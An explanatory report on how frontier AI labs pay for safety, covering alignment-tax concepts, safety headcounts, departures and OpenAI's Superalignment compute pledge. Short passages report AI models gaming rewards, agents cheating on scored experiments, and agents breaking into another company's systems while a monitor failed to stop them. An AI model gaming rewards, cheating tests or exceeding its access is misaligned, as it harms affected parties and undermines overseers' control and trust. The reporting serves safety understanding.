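# What frontier AI companies spend on safety: staff, compute, money and testing time as measures of alignment cost

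## Alignment cost and how a company pays it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. A model that can write working software can also write malware, and it may pursue a task in ways its developer never wanted. Labs therefore study how models misbehave, pay people to rate answers, let testers probe a model before release, and run smaller models that check requests and answers once the product is live. Researchers call a system *aligned* when it acts as its developer intended. The *alignment tax*, or alignment cost, is what the developer gives up to achieve this.

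Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano contrasted an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants with one that is simply as competent as possible. If the two are in tension, the tax is the gap between them, which Christiano described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

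Later usage is broader. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. It warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost includes developers' time, extra compute (computing power, usually measured in hours of specialised chip use) and lost performance as well as money. The entry places the real case somewhere between two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI.

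### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the cost of alignment into three parts that a lab could measure separately. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who give feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, trained only on a large body of text, into one aligned enough to release.

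Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in compute. Suppose the aligned model does worse on some task, but regains its old level if it writes two answers and keeps the better one. It now uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%. The method is useful because compute has a price, so a company can express a drop in a test score as a sum of money.

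Leike estimated the development tax for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. In what he called a rough guess, InstructGPT probably cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of work, although Leike expected labs to put larger teams on more expensive models anyway. This makes a *safety share*, meaning safety's part of some stated total, harder to interpret. If alignment costs $10 million whatever the model's size, it is 10% of a $100 million project and 1% of a $1 billion project, but the smaller share does not mean that the second lab is less careful.

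OpenAI took about nine months to collect examples, train GPT-3 on them, gather human comparisons and evaluate the result. By the time Leike wrote, the company could do this in three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the trend to continue by itself, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, especially once they do work that people struggle to judge, and the infrastructure for those techniques did not yet exist.

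A safety method can require little of one of these resources and a lot of another. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates schemes for training advanced AIs to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but poor on date because they would probably take longer to get right.

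### Why the size of the cost matters

Christiano had argued before the 2019 talk that safety methods must be *competitive*. His *Desiderata for AI alignment* points out that a developer can always avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much it has to sacrifice for safety. A developer who adopts an expensive safety method alone ends up with a weaker or costlier system and loses ground to rivals who skip it. By default, the most efficient systems come from whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation or an agreement among developers could prevent this, but agreement is harder to reach when the method is more expensive, especially between countries. Christiano therefore wanted methods whose extra cost grows more slowly than the systems themselves, so that the fraction of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI becomes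 more powerful. He also favoured such methods because it is easy to recognise a method that costs almost nothing, but very hard to predict how much a more expensive one will cost.

A shrinking safety share can mean either success, by Christiano's criterion, or neglect, and we cannot tell which from the share alone.

Leike argues that if an aligned model does worse at something, customers who care about it can move to a competitor, which is easy when they use the model through a software interface. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which were more widely adopted. Leike notes that this is weak evidence because the products also differed in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues made the same commercial argument in their 2022 paper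 on InstructGPT, saying that a tax encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

A company would face pressure to limit safety work even without competitors, because customers value a weaker model less and the company loses income with every day of delay. Timing adds to the problem, as *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes. A company that has suffered a public failure probably wishes it had been more cautious, but before the failure it is more aware of the faster rival and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

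How large an alignment tax a company can bear depends on which cost the tax is added to. Leike considers a future in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing each new model, a 1,000% tax on it would raise that figure to only 11%. The same tax on the cost of running a product would make it eleven times as expensive to run, and it would have no customers.

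According to LessWrong, Christiano describes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Developers and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), placed much policy work in the first category, as improving "our ability to pay technical taxes". Technical research mostly helps reduce the tax. What labs spend is evidence about their willingness to pay it.

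### From the model to the company

Most published measurements of alignment cost concern one model at a time. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this cost, or "tax", for models that reason step by step as J₀ − J₁, where J₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards. If the score has not fallen, the tax is zero. The amounts can be small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of safety training with the standard form on three small open models. The staged form cut the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage points and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

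Test scores and refusals do not capture the full alignment cost. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measured the cost across languages, found that refusals accounted for most of the lost usefulness on one set of prompts but much less on two others. On those two sets, the models still answered, but their answers had become worse in ways that only side-by-side comparison revealed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

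The baseline for a single model is the same model before safety training, but a company has no equivalent. Nobody can observe an OpenAI that is identical except that it does not care about safety, and compare the two budgets. A performance tax of zero also doesn't show how many people worked for how long to achieve it. The organisation bears this second cost in people, compute, money and time.

Between February and early summer 2026, Anthropic gave up staff, compute, money and time for alignment and security, none of which a benchmark would measure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, along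 with the compute used, after the model began to game its rewards. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, at some cost in future sales that Anthropic did not estimate. For about a month from April, it also froze all changes to its production training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn, while staff rebuilt the system that managed them.

The four forms overlap, so adding them up would count some things twice. An engineer's salary counts as both staff and money. Three lost days of training mean both lost chip-hours and a later release. The four forms also have no common unit. A lab short of chips may find it much easier to hire twenty safety researchers than to give them the compute they ask for, and its headcount would then make it look more generous than it is.

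### What spending reveals

Alignment cost, willingness to pay and observed spending are easy to confuse. The alignment cost is the least a company would have to give up to make a system acceptably safe. Its *willingness to pay* is the most it would give up for that safety before choosing to go without. A company that understands its situation will make its system acceptably safe if its willingness to pay is at least as large as the alignment cost. Outsiders can't see either of these quantities. They see only what the company spends, and usually only part of that.

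If a company voluntarily spends *x*, its willingness to pay, *w*, is at least *x*. The true figure may be far higher, just as someone who buys a loaf of bread for two dollars might have been willing to pay five. The spending has to be voluntary because when a court or regulator forces a company to pay, the payment shows only that the company preferred paying to the penalty.

A refusal puts a ceiling on *w*, but one that applies much more narrowly. If a safety team asks for something with a known price and management turns it down, the company valued that item at less than that price at the time. Management may have thought the item would do little for safety, in which case the refusal is weak evidence of how much the company would pay for something that worked. We also can't put a figure on the ceiling without a price, which is a problem with the press reports of refused chip requests at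 OpenAI.

An imaginary lab spends $1 billion a year on research and development. It chooses to spend $30 million of that on safety, a safety share of 3%. The safety team asks for another $20 million worth of chips, and management refuses.

- The lab's willingness to pay for its present safety programme is at least $30 million.
- Its willingness to pay for the extra chips is below $20 million.
- The cost of acceptable safety could be $25 million, $45 million or $400 million.

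The lab might pay more for safety than $50 million, the sum of the first two figures. If the price of its present programme doubled to $60 million, for example, it might still pay. The third line, *c*, is the more serious gap. If *c* is $25 million, the lab may already be spending more than it needs to. If *c* is $45 million, the lab is $15 million short, and might or might not find the difference for a proposal it believed in. If *c* is $400 million, the lab's spending falls far short. The accounts look the same in every case, because they record only what the lab chose to do about the technical problem, while *c* depends on how hard that problem is.

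A company's *w* can also change. If Christiano is right about competition, a lab will pay more when its rivals must pay too. Anthropic reports how it divides its compute, among other things, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and states there that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of development. An observed floor or ceiling on *w* therefore applies to a particular date and state of the market. A lab may also be more willing to pause when others do.

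### Spending that also sells the product

The money in *x* often bought more than safety, contrary to the assumption so far. *Dual-purpose work* makes a model safer and also more useful or more capable, so an accountant could count it as spending on either purpose. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that fund alignment in the public interest, starts from the observation that such work matters both commercially and for safety.

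InstructGPT is the clearest case. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to base models of similar size. In human evaluations, even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on average. The performance tax was negative because alignment made the product better, at least before counting the content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) raises the possibility that this holds more widely. That would be good news about *c*, but a negative tax makes *x* harder to interpret, because even a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to pay for InstructGPT.

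In principle, the remedy is to subtract any spending that the company recovers through revenue. Suppose the imaginary lab spends $18 million of its $30 million on training its assistant to follow instructions, and recovers all of it from customers. The lower bound on the lab's willingness to pay for safety then drops to $12 million, and the safety share drops from 3% to 1.2%. Money spent to avoid lawsuits and scandals still belongs in *w*, because the company is paying for safety, though from a selfish motive.

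In practice, outsiders can rarely do the subtraction, and insiders might struggle too. Some of the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned went to work on reliability, which paying customers want anyway. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use, for faults ranging from tasks a model could cheat on to broken tasks. Repairing a broken task helps produce a more capable model, whether or not anyone is worried about its behaviour.

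## Counting the people who work on safety

Outsiders can estimate safety staff more easily than compute, money or testing time, because employees have job titles, sign papers and announce their departures, while companies keep chip-hours and budgets private. A staff share is the number of people who work on safety divided by the number in some larger group. There is no agreed definition of who belongs in either group, and two recent counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of thirteen.

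### Who counts, and out of what total

The narrowest definition of safety staff covers only researchers who study how to control systems more capable than today's. People at OpenAI called this work *AGI safety*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the company's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. A broader definition adds people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and *red-teamers*, who attack a model to find its weak points. The broadest definition also includes trust and safety staff, who handle fraud, abuse and harmful content in the live product. Every large internet company employs such staff, whether or not it is concerned about losing control of an AI.

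Some jobs fit none of these definitions neatly. A policy researcher may work on catastrophic risk one month and on a reply to a regulator the next. An engineer who trains an assistant to follow instructions does dual-purpose work. People who count safety staff usually convert divided time into full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one. But only those two people, and perhaps their managers, know how much of their time goes to safety.

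The total used to calculate the safety share matters just as much. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, of whom 600 do research, including 60 on safety. Safety researchers make up 2% of its staff and 10% of its research staff. If the lab then hires 1,000 salespeople, the first share drops to 1.5% and the second stays at 10%. The share of research staff is better evidence of how a lab divides its scientific effort, but outsiders usually know only the total headcount.

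Estimates of safety staff come from company web pages, the author lists of papers, professional profiles such as those on LinkedIn, and insiders. Public sources miss people who publish nothing, and job titles change with every reorganisation. Insiders know who does the safety work, but they rely on memory, and those who speak publicly have often left in disagreement.

### Two counts of the same companies

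In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety.

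The summary also gives figures of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes both figures, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The average clearly represents xAI poorly. Olson calls the count a rough estimate. According to Mentat, the column does not explain the counting method or define a safety role, so nobody can be sure that a count next year would use the same criteria.

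A narrower count, from September 2025, covered the whole field. The analyst looked for organisations with an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. The totals were about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. For the labs, the analyst worked from research agendas and papers, and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had another ten people working on governance.

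Those 85 technical researchers are less than a quarter of Olson's total. Olson included a fourth company, but it adds almost nobody. Hiring is also very unlikely to explain the gap, because the counts are only six months apart. The two counters must have defined safety work differently, above all at OpenAI.

Readers raised several objections to the field count. One was surprised at how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The analyst conceded that those numbers might be too low, because both labs had grown quickly and many staff might work on safety some of the time. Another reader argued that the count covered only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and had probably missed many people who do the same work under another name, for instance in universities. Some figures may also have been too high. An employee of a research centre listed with 25 people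 guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of the most advanced AI.

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety ranges from a third of one per cent to more than four per cent, depending only on the definition used. The company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's column.

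| Who counts as safety staff at OpenAI | People | Share of 4,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety researchers (2025) | 15 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus governance staff (2025) | 25 | 0.6% |
| Everyone working full-time on safety, undefined (2026) | about 200 | 4.4% |

The first two shares were probably somewhat higher in 2025, when OpenAI was smaller. The company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, adding jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. If its 200 safety staff all stayed and nobody joined them, their share would fall to 2.5%. A critic could fairly call that a change of priorities, though no safety work would have stopped.

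### People who left and teams that closed

A change over time can be more informative than a single share, provided that the same person counts the same group twice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave figures close to this in an interview with Fortune. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which reports the interview, names ten who had left, including the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Kokotajlo attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than to a coordinated walkout.

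These are round numbers from a critic's memory. They are consistent with the 15 technical researchers in the field count a year later, though the two definitions may differ. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the count but said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some members of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024, had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and that other employees worked on the safety of current models. On a broader definition, OpenAI's safety staff may well have grown during the same months.

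Researchers who leave one lab sometimes continue safety work at another. Schulman went to Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the ten, was doing alignment research there by 2026. A resignation is also weaker evidence than a budget cut of a company's willingness to spend on safety, because the company may have wanted to keep the researcher. Whether it filled the post would be better evidence.

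OpenAI has also closed or rearranged several safety teams. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's work as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society at large. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. The team's seven members were responsible for making sure that the company's work benefits humanity. Intelligibberish reports that they moved to other jobs in the company, and that their leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI.

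In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A headcount would be the same whether such a merger gave safety staff more say over how the company trains its models or made it easier for research managers to overrule them.

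A month later, a dispute arose over what counts as closing a team. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of teams might show a closure even though the number of people had not changed. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, which neither count would measure.

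Anthropic has lost senior safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. The resignation letter, quoted by Intelligibberish, describes "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". The public record on departures is much fuller for OpenAI than for its rivals, partly because so many people have left and probably also because the press follows the company closely.

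### The departures of October 2026

In the first three days of October 2026, news came out that four more people had left OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, and a fourth employee, David Robinson, had resigned. Some coverage treated the dismissals and the resignation as one event, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, they had different causes.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the three dismissed researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work". The company has not disclosed what the information was, and the coverage contained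 no statement from the researchers (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*).

Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, thought this silence was a problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes him as accepting that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. He thought the type of information mattered because only that could justify such a drastic and possibly damaging step. Not knowing what type of information was shared also makes the dismissals nearly useless as evidence about OpenAI's priorities. A company that cared a great deal about safety might also have dismissed the three if the breach was serious, but the decision would look very different if they had passed on something outsiders needed to judge a danger.

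Robinson left by choice and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules on which dangers it tests for and how it responds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that its source report didn't mention any connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

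Robinson's argument starts from OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He writes that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. His main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they failed again when a monitor sent an alert without shutting the model down. Staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

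Robinson thinks a lab with this much power should run like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that pressing one wrong button does not cause a disaster. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarises his essay's other main points in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapse. People were so busy rushing to the next launch that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He proposes that AI companies borrow much more from industries with long experience of safety, and that before building much stronger systems they develop the science needed to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He expects the pressure to do this to come from outside the companies.

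OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness, which Robinson partly concedes in the second proposal. Nobody understands why a model misbehaves as well as engineers understand how a reactor melts down, so experienced safety engineers have less knowledge to apply.

Very little of Robinson's criticism is about staff numbers. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes him as writing, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." If OpenAI doubled its safety staff with people of the same background and kept the same launch schedule, the safety share of its staff would nearly double, but most of his complaints would still apply. On 10 September, less than a month before his essay appeared, Robinson was still advertising for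 a safety transparency editor, which anyone tracking vacancies would have taken as a sign of growth.

### Publications and job adverts

Outsiders who cannot see a lab's staff list can look at what the staff publish. One analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model, given only the titles, estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company showing how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

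The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which is surprising given Anthropic's reputation as the lab most concerned with safety. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. The analyst also warned that the link between publications and real effort was doubtful, and readers soon pointed out specific problems. The analyst had left out a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its alignment research. One reader listed 15 kinds of missing post and said there were many others, a large omission from a sample of 86. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its apparent safety share.

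The most damaging objection was that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models but publish safety research much more freely. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes all 10 safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects. Safety is 10% of its research but 50% of its publications. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only five of the capabilities projects, safety rises to 67% of its publications, even though its research has not changed.

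Vacancies have a different bias, because they show which jobs a company wants to fill, not whom it already employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, analysed the labs' career pages in early March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* They found that go-to-market jobs (sales and related work) had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They gave no separate figure for safety, so their results are more useful for estimating how the total workforce is changing than for counting safety staff. With this pattern of hiring, safety's share of the total workforce will tend to shrink even if its share of research staff stays the same.

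Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advert may lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Job categories can also mislead. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous web page based on 3,156 openings at 25 labs in May 2026, lists 58 trust and safety roles at OpenAI and 195 go-to-market roles, with the latter making up 29% of the company's total. That implies about 670 openings, nearly 9% of them in trust and safety, which is twice the share of safety staff in the broadest count of OpenAI's workforce. This does not show that OpenAI was doubling its commitment, because many trust and safety jobs deal with ordinary abuse of a product, and a vacancy for an alignment researcher could easily be listed under research.

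### When agents do the research

All these measures rely on the assumption that people do the safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI agents can replace people on one kind of task, mitigating known alignment failures. The ten failures they chose included deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared their results, but they could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method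 failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

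Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, not counting rent for the chips they trained on, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues make clear that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it benefits from luck. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

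A second experiment came closer to a lab's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit covers only those failures, so the seven-point gap does not measure everything that Anthropic's alignment staff contribute.

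If a lab can use agents like these, its headcount no longer measures how much safety research it does. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers with ten agents each and 500 capabilities researchers with 100 agents each. Safety has 9% of the researchers but 1% of the agents. The reverse could also happen, with a small safety team running most of a lab's agents. In both cases, compute determines how much work gets done, and headcount doesn't measure compute.

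Humans still chose the failures and the tests in these experiments, and Chen and colleagues expect people to refine what the agents find. The agents also needed supervision. Of their 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance, although none of these became a reported result. Supervision is much harder on tasks without a reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of such tasks, and that agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human reviewers notice, even if no agent attempts sabotage. The lab would then be confident in an unsafe model. More reviewers would help only if they could recognise the errors, so for this work a lab's staff share matters less than how many of its people have that skill and enough time to use it.

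## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's compute. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people. It planned to rely much more on compute than on staff. It would build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence.

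In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview published three weeks later, Leike said that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year and was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. It had about 25 when OpenAI closed it in May 2024. The team had grown roughly as planned, so tracking its headcount would not have revealed the problem, which was with compute. Whether OpenAI broke its compute pledge depends a good deal on what exactly it promised.

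### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the pledge twice. OpenAI announces the new team in the opening lines and dedicates the compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence in general. Neither sentence includes a number of chips.

The compute "secured to date" was a fixed amount. In two interviews that summer, Leike said it included everything OpenAI could use at the time and everything it had placed purchase orders for, but not chips ordered later. When AXRP's host asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as it bought more, Leike said it would depend on how things went. He said the team might need much less than its 20%, or might have to ask for more.

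It is unclear how the compute was to be spread over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, cites a source who said that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The promise could have meant 5% a year because 5% of the compute for four years adds up to the same amount as 20% for one year.

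The third gap is who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, from developing methods to deploying them. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might invent a method, and a team with more experience of very large training runs might then use most of the compute to run it.

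People left out much of this detail when they repeated the pledge. The host of 80,000 Hours introduced Leike by telling listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, but didn't mention a date. The South China Morning Post wrote that the 20% would come from compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily suggest that future purchases counted. OpenAI's compute was growing quickly, so a fifth of what it owned in July 2023 was much less than a fifth of what it would own later.

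### Why the team wanted so much compute

Leike gave AXRP two reasons for choosing 20% over, say, 5% or 80%. The figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and Leike thought it plausible that it exceeded all other investments in alignment combined. But OpenAI also needed a lot of compute to keep training frontier models, and a much larger promise would have raised doubts about whether the company could keep it.

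A sceptical listener of 80,000 Hours asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities by even more. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase. Leike added that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment, which makes it useful evidence of how much the company was willing to devote to alignment.

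OpenAI planned to use the compute for alignment in several ways. One was *scalable oversight*, in which AI assistants help people check work that is too complicated for them to judge alone, and more compute allows more thorough checking. Another was automated interpretability. The team had used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to, and the same method could in principle cover every neuron in a far larger model. The automated alignment researcher itself would use the most compute, because once it worked, OpenAI could run a great many copies of it.

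None of this was ready in 2023. Leike told 80,000 Hours that no existing method was really fit to run at scale, and told AXRP that the team still had a lot to learn about spending the compute wisely. Leike hoped to know within two years which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it within three. On that schedule, it would have made sense to use little of the compute at first and most of it near the end. So low spending in the first year does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its pledge. Refusing compute to researchers who had a use for it is much stronger evidence.

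Leike had not expected this difficulty. He had told 80,000 Hours that if the team had a good plan for using more than its 20%, it could make a strong case for getting more.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

According to Kahn, the team got its compute through the same system as everyone else at OpenAI. The company set each group's allocation in a budget it revised every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings, usually for a new project, could ask for "flex" compute. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI had set the promised chips aside.

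Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock of compute. They also said management routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though its total use was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

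In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and these sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since the shortage may have begun early and then worsened. If compute was plentiful until Sutskever fell out with Altman, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise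 and the team then lost an internal struggle. If it was scarce from July 2023, the promise never had much effect on the budget.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. Fortune (2024) quoted posts in which Leike described disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time. Leike also wrote in those posts, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", and dated the difficulties to "the past few months", which fits the majority's account better than the dissenter's. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

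The other testimony is consistent with this. OODA Loop carried an account from a person on the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. This person may be one of Kahn's six sources, so should not be counted as a seventh. Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, testified under his own name to a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

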